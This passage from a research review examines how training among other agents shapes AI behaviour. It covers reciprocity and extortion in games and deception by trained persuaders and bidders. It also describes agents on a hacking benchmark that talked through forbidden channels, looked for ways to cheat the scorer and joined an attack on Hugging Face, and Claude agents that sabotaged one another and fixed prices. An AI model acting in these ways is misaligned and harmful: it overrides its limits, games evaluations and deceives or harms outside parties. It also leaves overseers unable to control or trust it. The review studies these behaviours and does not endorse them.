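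With these changes, novices learned from the experts and later did better on their own than agents that had always trained alone. In new worlds with new experts, they used the experts' behaviour to work out what to do. They gained this general skill by training with others, but only after the designers had given them a way and a reason to learn it. The agents also followed experts only when it helped them, which suggests that following was an instrumental goal rather than a drive to conform.

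Even with these changes, novices in a richer world showed no sign of learning from experts. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) used a game based on Minecraft, in which agents gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and earn a point for each of 22 achievements. Novices that could see experts averaged 14.4 achievements, and those that could not averaged 15.4. With the prediction method of Ndousse and colleagues, novices that could see experts also averaged 15.4. These differences are well within the spread of the results.

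When four agents learned together from scratch, each one mostly worked at crafting tables that others had built, and used its own less than 10% of the time. The groups were more likely than solitary agents to reach some difficult achievements, such as collecting coal, although their overall scores were similar. Using its neighbours' tables does not make an agent more skilled, and it may do worse in a world where it has to build its own.

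Competition did not help either. When Ye and colleagues gave agents a point for each attack on another agent and took away half a point for being attacked, the agents reached fewer achievements. But the new reward gave agents something to do other than pursue achievements, which weakens this result as evidence against competition. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, agents beat the other side by building and climbing.

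## How training in games changes behaviour towards others

While the SPIRAL experiments measured reasoning, several others from 2025 and 2026 measured how agents treat one another in games where they can share, exploit or deceive. Language models already have habits in such games before they train on them, and these are the baseline for judging what training adds.

### What models bring from pretraining

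Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that predicting text, as language models do in pretraining, is a solitary act. A model that predicts a story about a fishing village loses nothing when the fish run out, so it never faces the conflict of interests that makes cooperation difficult. It may still pick up a tendency to cooperate, because people's writing generally approves of cooperation. Downes and colleagues cite a study of Llama-3-8B in which this tendency was stronger after pretraining alone than after further training as an assistant. Training for helpfulness is therefore probably not its source, although the evidence comes from one pair of models and one game.

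Downes and colleagues also ran a pilot with 540 agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four agents drew materials from a shared store over eight periods, and each agent could request up to 36 units per period. In one version, the materials had no lasting use. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, used 20 units per period, and dropped out permanently if its reserve ran out. An agent needed 160 units to survive all eight periods, so it had to draw at least 110 from the store, an average of 13.75 per period.

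After the game, the remaining agents stated how much they would take for each amount that the others might take. No agent chose the maximum in every case. In a well-known experiment with people, which used a different game, about 30% were free riders. Some agents took too little for their own good. Depending on the model, 22% to 32% of the agents with a reserve ran out.

However, the pilot can't show that the agents were cooperating, because no agent could affect another. The program granted every request in full, even if the store held too little, and the store always refilled enough for the game to go on. An agent that took 36 units every period would have survived comfortably without harming anyone. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest that the agents were following the description of a shared store rather than the game's actual rules.

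The agents' restraint also depended on the game continuing. When the materials had no lasting use, the Claude agents took on average 17.7 units more in the last period than in the middle of the game. We would expect this if they saved materials only so that some would be left later.

Recent models show little sign of a cooperative tendency when told to put their own score first. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. When they played each game only once, the five newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

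Models can also fail to help others when they are instructed to and lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Agents kept any information they sent and were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple cooperative program, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many.

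To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered all requests, o3 reached 95% of the cooperative program's output, so it could do the rest of the work. When a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. In that same setup, o3-mini's output fell to 17%, although it answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version. The large number of automatic requests may therefore account for some of the apparent unwillingness.

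o3 seems to have withheld information because it misjudged the situation, rather than out of spite. It would have lost nothing by sharing, but in its private notes it described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip" in a game with nothing to bargain for. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled its output. We can't tell from the experiment which part of o3's training taught it to bargain.

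### Which experiments trained agents against adapting rivals?

To find out what a co-adapting population adds to these habits, researchers have to change a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) while its rivals are also learning. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through self-play. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained much smaller networks against a mixture of learning and fixed opponents.

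Other experiments involve competition or experience but lack one of these elements. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience that never changed. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own instructions. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) added lessons from earlier games to the players' prompts. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best.

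| Experiment | Did training change the weights? | Did the rivals adapt? | Where did researchers look for the new behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues, self-play | Yes | Yes | Same games, including new opponents |
| Piche and colleagues, frozen opponents | Yes | No | Same game |
| Weis and colleagues | Yes | In half of the games | Same game |
| El and Zou | Yes | No | Same tasks, with new products, candidates and news stories |
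| Ying and colleagues | No, the agent rewrote its instructions | No | New scenarios of the same kind |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | No, the prompts included lessons | Yes, all players received lessons | A longer game with different rules |
| Tewolde and colleagues, simulated selection | No, successful models spread | The mix of models changed | Same games |
| Downes and colleagues | No | No | No training |
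| Yadav and colleagues | No | No | No training |

The two experiments that trained weights against adapting rivals tested behaviour only in the games used for training. Only Madmoun and Lahlou tested whether behaviour changed in a different game, but they modified the prompt, not the weights.

### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Piche and colleagues used three games for two players, each lasting ten rounds. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The researchers disguised the game by calling the choices A and B.

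Another game, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk. In each round, both get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends a message and then claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

The pair does best when both players tell the truth and give all the coins to the one who values them more. That player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, for an average of 50, and luck evens out their scores over many rounds. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. When the player who values the coins less is greedy, it gains 5 points and its partner loses 50.

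When each side learned only from its own points, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated more at first and then drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

In repeated games, agents can escape mutual defection with tit-for-tat, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 points, while one that always defects earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). But cooperating earns more only if the partner reciprocates reliably, and early in training neither side does.

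Piche and colleagues' remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes what training reinforces. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out for a player than expected. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ

where Bₜ is the partner's advantage at time t and the sum measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount factor.

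Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the agent has been doing well and the sum is 2, the result is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training strengthens the generous move. If the sum is −2, the result is −4, and training weakens it. The agent learns to be generous to a partner who has treated it well and to retaliate against one who has not.

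Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with Advantage Alignment eight times. In Trust-and-Split, pairs of these models averaged 41.6 points, compared with 27.5 for greedy pairs. Against a greedy opponent, they scored 26.2 to its 30.0. Models trained to maximise the pair's total averaged 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against a greedy opponent, which scored 50.6. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs still ended in greedy play.

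The models that learned to reciprocate don't appear especially concerned for their partners. In a bargaining game without messages, they earned 134 points against a partner that always cooperated, while the partner earned 103. Their reciprocity also came from a training rule that refers explicitly to the partner's gains, so the designers supplied an essential part of it, as they did in the experiments with built-in fairness.

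### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues got agents to cooperate by varying their opponents, using ordinary reinforcement learning with no reward term for the partner's gains. The agents were small networks that could use the whole history of a game. They played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, half against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the other player's moves what kind of opponent they faced.

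Under these conditions, agents learned to cooperate with either of two learning methods. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when Weis and colleagues kept the mixture of opponents but told the agents at the start of each game whom they were facing.

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by a surprising route, which they tested one step at a time:

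1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to work out during a game how its opponent behaved, and to switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the other player's best option while keeping the larger share of the benefit.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced the more cooperative play.

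Suppose an extorter in Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma never cooperates after mutual defection but cooperates 64% of the time with a partner that always cooperates. The partner then averages 0.64 × 3 = 1.9 points, more than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection, while the extorter averages 0.64 × 3 + 0.36 × 5 = 3.7. A partner that adapts during the game will therefore give in and cooperate, but one that keeps defecting cannot be extorted.

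This may also explain why labelling the opponents prevented cooperation. An agent that knows whom it is facing does not need to adapt during the game, so an extorter has no adaptation to exploit. It can also use a separate policy against other learners, which makes those games much like training against learners alone.

One of the comparisons changed two things at once for one of the two learning methods. Removing the fixed strategies also removed an initial stage in which the network learned to predict games between such strategies, so either change could have contributed to that method's result. The other method had no such stage and gave the same result.

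Cooperation that arises in this way need not involve concern for the partner. Each agent began by trying to get more than its share. An agent that has learned the best response to every fixed strategy should defect against a partner that always cooperates, because that partner never retaliates. Weis and colleagues used only the prisoner's dilemma, so we do not know whether their agents would cooperate in another game.

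### Deception without adapting rivals

El and Zou trained a Qwen and a Llama model to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the one that the majority preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful, and used another model to check new messages for false claims. These are the results for the variant:

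| Share of messages with false claims | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou highlight a 189% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular with the audience, so deception is not the only way to win over this audience.

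Training Qwen without the comments raised the share of its sales pitches that were misleading from 0.9% to 1.4%, but raised its win rate against its earlier self by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The extra misleading pitches can hardly have won it many customers. Llama's gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained model's pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

Both messages came from the same model and neither could affect the other, although El and Zou describe this as competition. The audience didn't become warier, and no rival exposed a false claim. Their experiment shows what can happen when training rewards persuasion. A developer could also reward persuasion by having people rate one message at a time. The experiment doesn't show what further effect rivals that learn from one another would have.

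Ying and colleagues studied agents that bid for contracts. In one scenario, a client needs a website within 14 days and has at most $5,000 to spend. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise what the client wants. The client sees only what they say. After a session, one of the two bidders reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions once, while the other did neither.

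The bidders that revised their instructions won between 20% and 56% of contracts, depending on the model and on whether the instructions allowed deception, compared with at most 12% before. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously, but the bidders had already made false claims in 84% to 98% of sessions before they revised anything. They deceived more after revising. For example, when its instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5 made false claims in 78% of its turns, up from 64%.

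Ying and colleagues also call deception evolutionarily stable, but a single revision by one of two bidders can't show that honest bidders would fail to spread.

The researchers did test whether the revised strategies worked elsewhere, by trying them in nine new bidding scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every contract after being told to evolve deceptive strategies, while Qwen won only 67% after being told to be honest. This difference may not mean that deception carries over better than honesty, because the instructions to be honest did not make the agents honest. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session after receiving them, compared with about 3.7 after reflecting without guidance. In the new scenarios, as in the original ones, deception was also profitable because the client couldn't check what it was told.

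### Lessons carried into another game

Madmoun and Lahlou tested whether experience in some games would change behaviour in another. Groups of four language models played short prisoner's dilemmas, then a three-round game in which players contribute to a common fund, and finally a ten-round version in which they could also pay to punish one another. Between stages, another model wrote strategic lessons from what had happened, and the researchers added these to the players' prompts.

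In the final game, these players earned 153.6 tokens on average, 27% less than the 211.7 earned by players who had not played the earlier games. Madmoun and Lahlou call the cause "learned pessimism". One agent reasoned from the earlier games that mutual defection was bound to dominate, so it should defect from the first round.

Players who went through the same sequence of games but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1 tokens. This was more than players who had skipped the earlier games, so the games themselves did not lower earnings. Madmoun and Lahlou found signs of pessimism in 62% of the reasoning they examined from players given strategic lessons, and in less than 5% from players given bland advice. The strategic lessons described short games in which defection was the rational choice, and the players applied them to a longer game where cooperation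 could work. Madmoun and Lahlou note that lessons from games that favour cooperation might have had a different effect.

This is the clearest case of a change that appeared outside the game that produced it. But the change was in the players' prompts, and it concerned what they expected of others, not what they wanted. Someone who expects to be cheated may defect without wishing anyone harm. Another of Madmoun and Lahlou's experiments shows how much such expectations matter. In a stag hunt, where cooperating gives the highest reward but only if everyone does it, groups of four different models never cooperated. When each player could first send a single word, the cooperation rate rose to 97% without any training.

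### What payoffs and opponents explain

Piche and colleagues also trained models against frozen opponents, which helps separate the effect of an opponent's strategy from the effect of its learning. A Qwen model trained against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it in Trust-and-Split. The Qwen model sometimes lied about the rules, insisting, for example, that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B gave up coins as a result. Lying had offered little gain in self-play, where both sides ended up claiming everything anyway.

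A new learner trained by the ordinary method became cooperative when it played against a frozen model that had learned to reciprocate through Advantage Alignment. Because the opponent's weights were fixed, the difference came from how it responded to greed within a game. Training in a co-adapting population can therefore make agents exploitative or cooperative, depending on the strategies in the population, and training against a frozen opponent with the same strategy can have the same effect.

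Tewolde and colleagues show how changing the rules can reverse the effect of selection. They started with an equal mix of six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that scored above average. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Version of the games | Equal mix of models | After selection |
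|---|---|---|
| Played once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| With a mediator that players can let decide for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| With contracts that attach payments to actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 3. If the game is played once, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In the repeated version, each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. With a partner that cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, cooperating throughout earns an average of 5 × 2 = 10 points, whereas defecting throughout earns 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. Selection on the models' own payoffs therefore favours those that cooperate with such partners.

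Repeating the games was not enough to produce cooperation in Piche and colleagues' self-play, even though players could respond to each other's behaviour, as they could in Tewolde and colleagues' simulation. The models in that simulation were already able to reciprocate, so selection only had to spread the ones that did it well. The models in self-play had to learn to reciprocate while their partners were still becoming greedier.

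Varied opponents can help with that discovery, but some kinds of variety help more than others. Piche and colleagues kept earlier versions of their models as opponents. In one game, this raised the average payoff from 83 to 111 when they used Advantage Alignment. With the ordinary learning rule, models that played against earlier versions still became greedy. Weis and colleagues used random strategies, which differed much more than these earlier versions in how they responded to cooperation and defection. This gave agents a reason to find out how each opponent would react. The learners did not cooperate without these random strategies, even though the strategies themselves never learned.

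The payoffs and the opponents' strategies explain most of the changes in behaviour, so we needn't assume that the agents acquired new motivations. They explain o3's refusal to share free information less well, because o3 gained nothing by withholding it. But Yadav and colleagues found that behaviour in a finished model, so we can't attribute it to training among other agents.

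## Do social habits persist where they no longer pay?

Unlike o3, which kept free information to itself, agents running on newer OpenAI models helped one another in July 2026, even though their instructions gave them no reason to. Some risked failing their own task to help.

### Agents that were meant to work alone

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

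OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent had its own task and no permitted way to contact the others. About 95% of the agents later involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these noticed that other agents were using the same internal service, and left a request for help there. Within a few hours, over 50 agents had exchanged more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They used the service mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test's scorer worked.

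OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents in the test never found the board. Those that did were mainly agents that had made no progress alone, so they are not a random sample.

These agents had good selfish reasons to cooperate. One agent's success took nothing away from another's, and a general way to pass would have helped them all. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 25 were following an assignment. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours.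 The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but on this evidence most agents joined for something that could help with their own task.

### What the agents risked for one another

Agents usually posted their discoveries without asking for anything in return, and explicit trades were rare. The founder of the board sent its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger compute budget. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, such as agents working only on their own task while urging others to do work that would benefit everyone.

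An agent loses little by sharing a discovery, so sharing is weak evidence of concern for others. The experiments that agents ran for the group are more informative, because some of them could harm the agent that ran them but not help it. In some of these, the result would reach the board only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so the agent could learn nothing from it, and a mistake could spoil its score. In others, a failed attempt would make the agent's own task impossible.

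Other experiments could crash the agent. One agent asked another, which called itself 53927, to volunteer for such a test and warned that 53927 would risk its small remaining budget. Agent 53927 announced the experiment and was not heard from again. Others then told everyone not to repeat it. During a later series of tests, seven agents stopped running within five minutes. No more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that the tests caused this.

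Some agents volunteered to run experiments, and others had to be persuaded. A coordinator called PHASEONE[big], which sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, often told long-running agents to act as recruiters. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into running experiments.

The agents gave several motives in their private reasoning. One noted that the information from its experiment was "not useful to us, but shared pool", and went ahead. Another called such a step altruistic, and a third worried that it might be unfair to keep a discovery to itself. The last two are the investigators' paraphrases, because OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty extracts word for word.

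### Refusals and their limits

OpenAI quotes some agents that saw the attack being discussed on the board, judged it unethical and refused to take part. Another agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board to approve or veto the email. A second agent vetoed it because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Such scruples rarely stopped agents from joining the attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when it grew, over 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. The population's behaviour fits Hubinger's warning about agents that cooperate with each other but not with people, although it doesn't show how they came to be that way.

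### What OpenAI says about the training

OpenAI trains some models on tasks where they can delegate work to other agents and message them through an official tool. In most training tasks, though, agents are supposed to be isolated. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed earlier training records and found rare cases in which agents without this tool had collaborated through unofficial channels. It believes this began as "generalization from multi-agent training".

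OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the same explanation and adds that training then reinforced the behaviour. In May, for example, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Such notes developed into an earlier message board, and the research model behind most of the July activity trained while that board existed. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more frequent.

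If agents' notes changed what other agents could achieve while all of them were still learning, the agents were, by accident, a co-adapting population during that part of training. That would explain why they learned to look for messages and ask for help, since an agent that obtains a missing file can finish its task and earn a reward. It is less clear why training would reinforce answering, because an agent that uploads a file for another agent gains nothing if its reward depends only on its own task.

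This difficulty has two possible answers. OpenAI says that many of the messages began as notes an agent left for itself, so the writer may not have meant to help anyone. OpenAI's example of a typical message also offers the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another, so the writer may get something in return. Neither explains why an agent would leave messages to help others after it had stopped running.

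OpenAI describes its explanation as a belief. Its evidence comes from reviewing agents' recorded reasoning and actions, which can show when the behaviour appeared but not whether it would have appeared without training in teams. Wijk and colleagues' report is also missing some details of how the research model was trained, because OpenAI removed them. Neither the company post nor the technical report makes clear whether agents in a team shared a reward, which is the most important question.

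### Why would an agent give up its own score?

Suppose training did reward teams as a whole, with each member receiving one point for every member that passed. If five agents each have a 20% chance of passing, the expected number of passes is 5 × 0.2 = 1. If one agent gives up its own chance of passing in order to run an experiment that raises each of the others' chances to 30%, the expected number rises to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Training on the team's total would reinforce this sacrifice, but training on individual scores would discourage it, because the agent's own chance falls from 20% to zero.

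The same team would be wrong to make this sacrifice if its members had a 50% chance each. Four agents with a 60% chance can expect 2.4 passes, fewer than the 2.5 that five agents with a 50% chance can expect. In general, let p be the chance of passing that an agent gives up, B the number of extra passes that the others can expect as a result, and a, as in the deer hunt, the weight that the agent gives to another's result. The sacrifice is worthwhile to the agent if

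aB > p

With a weight of zero, an agent never makes the sacrifice if it has any chance of passing. An agent that has fully adopted the team's total as its goal has a weight of 1.

Obedience could produce the same behaviour without any concern for the group. A model trained to carry out a coordinating agent's assignments may learn to follow instructions it finds in its surroundings, because doing so usually leads to reward. It would then treat the board's coordinators much as it treated the coordinators in training. One researcher told the investigators that training in collaboration might explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers. However, an agent that only does part of someone else's task has no separate score to lose, so this training would not necessarily teach it to give up a score of its own.

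The agents may also have thought they had almost nothing to lose. Many had come across their answer in a way they expected the scorer to detect and reject. They called themselves "poisoned" and assumed they would fail whatever they did. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so some may have given up a real chance of passing. But what an agent's choice reveals about its motivation depends on what it believed it was giving up.

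An agent with no hope of passing could simply stop, so the fact that it gives up little by experimenting can't fully explain why it does so. But because it gives up so little, a very small concern for others would be enough. If an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of passing and that giving up this chance to run an experiment will produce 100 extra passes for others, it will run the experiment as long as it values another's pass more than 0.01/100, or one ten-thousandth, as much as its own.

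These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | An agent takes the risk when | An agent refuses when |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | The others stand to gain more than it loses | The gain to the others is too small, whoever is asking |
| Obedience to messages | Another agent tells it to | Nobody asks, or another agent forbids it |
| Low cost | It thinks its own task is lost | It still has a good chance of passing |

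### How well the cases fit

An agent that called itself 49903 had the idea for experiments that reported back after an agent had finished. Several agents nearing the end of their budgets tried them the same morning, before PHASEONE[big] began assigning recruiters to the project. They were responding to a suggestion, not an order, and some gave altruistic reasons, which suggests that obedience is not the whole explanation. Their behavior fits a shared team reward well, although agents that were about to finish also had less to lose.

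When its own turn came, 49903 backed out of a more ambitious experiment it had prepared, deleting it minutes before handing in its answer. It estimated that the experiment had a more than 10%, and perhaps more than 20%, chance of spoiling 49903's own result. The group already had an approach that 49903 thought would probably work, and it expected the new one to matter only if that approach failed, in less than 5% of cases.

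This resembles a calculation that a team reward would teach, except that 49903 compared the risk to itself with the chance that the experiment would matter, without multiplying that chance by the number of agents that might benefit. Suppose the experiment had a 5% chance of mattering and would then have let 100 others pass. The group could expect five extra passes, while 49903 could expect to lose at most about 0.2 of a pass. An agent that counted others' passes as much as its own would have gone ahead. Unless 49903 thought that the new approach would fail anyway, which its reasoning also suggests, its choice looks more like that of an agent that helps when it has little to lose.

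Agents that gave in to recruiters are harder to interpret. One agent, KAM1196A, had agreed to an experiment that could ruin its own task, reasoning that it should "obey collective". Later it tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness and the benefit to others mattered more. The investigators could not establish whether it then ran the experiment.

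All three explanations fit this case, because the recruiter told KAM1196A what to do, how many others would benefit and how little it had to lose. KAM1196A also mentioned fairness and seems to have cared about its earlier promise, which none of the three explanations covers. A model trained on human writing could have learned that promises should be kept without ever training in a team.

The case of an agent called EARLY[big] has the same problem. It had a very large budget left and hesitated to give it up. Other agents told it to sacrifice itself immediately, and it agreed after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another poisoned agent was allowed to run an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and it reasoned that it could not repair its position anyway.

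These overlaps arose partly because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and put pressure on them, so the agents under the most pressure often had the least to lose. Counting sacrifices would therefore not distinguish obedience from having little to lose. We also don't know how many agents refused the recruiters.

The best evidence for obedience comes from cases where the risk was to outsiders rather than to the agent's own score. OpenAI describes an agent that had concluded it should not take unauthorised action against an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Agents also often respected requests to wait, and the agent that wanted to send an email accepted a veto from a peer with no official authority over it.

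However, some agents ignored requests to pause, and others argued about tactics. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least some agents therefore cared who was giving the orders, though one acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

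Agents with something to lose are the best test of the explanation that agents helped because they had little to lose. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says that some agents with solvable tasks also took part. One solved its task in the intended way and confirmed to the others that the answer they had worked out for that task was correct. So an agent could help without having lost hope of passing. But an agent gives up far less by confirming an answer than by sacrificing its score, and none of the cases the investigators describe clearly shows an agent that expected to pass giving up that chance without being asked.

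The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find and summarise examples. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading and may have made the agents' motives look better than they were. An agent's stated reasons also may not have caused its behaviour.

The best explanation for these cases is that the agents were somewhat willing to help and gave up little by doing so. A shared team reward could have produced that willingness, and obedience seems to have directed it, but the agents need not have cared about the group as strongly as a weight of 1 would imply.

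### Was this a habit, a means or a drive?

Some of these agents wrote that an experiment would help others and not themselves, but ran it anyway.

The resemblance is incomplete because we don't know whether this kind of help was ever rewarded. If OpenAI rewarded whole teams, then helping had earned the agents reward, and they kept doing it in a test where it earned none. If it rewarded only individual results, their willingness to help must have come from somewhere else, such as human writing or training to be helpful.

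The urge to communicate is easier to explain. OpenAI erased the earlier board when it rebuilt the service in early July, and agents soon set up a new one by a different route. A narrow habit tied to the old board would have ended with it. But the agent that founded the new board wanted help with its own task, which is enough to explain why it communicated, so we don't need to assume a drive to do so.

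The setting matters too. OpenAI later found that its models' rate of attempted break-ins to infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The willingness to help peers might not fall with it, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the agents would behave everywhere as they did in July.

### Sabotage, truces and price-fixing among Claude agents

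Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents in a less friendly situation. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model were told to translate one program, each into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs with each of several models, each lasting up to four hours.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, shutting down rival programs and locking one another out of the computer. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended either without a settlement or with one agent winning by force. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often with apologies and a request for a human to decide.

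The 98% figure covers only how the conflicts ended. In some runs, a Mythos 5 agent locked out the others, then later reversed this and made peace. Agents could also agree to a truce without concern for others, since an endless fight prevents everyone from finishing.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a speed contest between the three versions. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, privately noted beforehand that it would probably win. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the task their users had given them. Like KAM1196A, they gave up their own goal partly because of an agreement with other agents, but here the agreement also ended a damaging conflict.

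Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell the same product, with equal costs and instructions to maximise their own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the sellers matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. They did not need to care about one another to cooperate at buyers' expense, because a price war would have cut all their profits.

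Much of the difference between the two companies' agents comes from their goals. OpenAI's agents could all pass the test, so one agent's discovery could help the rest, but only one of Anthropic's three translators could get what it wanted. As in self-play with separate rewards, sharing weights was not enough to make the translators cooperate.

Agents can work together differently even when their goals do not conflict. When Anthropic asked groups of Claude agents to build a computer game together, agents on older models often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 had a high rate of completed changes and also did a lot of work on shared files. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, organised projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents without any instructions to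 cooperate.

This difference may not be due to OpenAI's training in teams, because the agents also had different tasks, budgets and ways of communicating, and many of OpenAI's agents were desperate for help. Claude agents did better at another task, in which 45 of them shared a forum while searching software for security flaws. They specialised in different kinds of flaw and built their own tools, although they depended less on one another's work than the game builders did.

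Neither company has disclosed how much its models trained with other agents, whether those agents were learning at the same time, or how it divided the reward. The comparison therefore can't show how training in a population affected either company's models. Giving both companies' models the same tasks would not solve this, because the models differ in much more than their experience of other agents.

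## How to test whether a population changes motivation

A fairer comparison needs agents that start out alike and then train alongside different agents. The experiment proposed below is designed to make that comparison. Most of its parts come from published studies, but none of the experiments described so far combines them.

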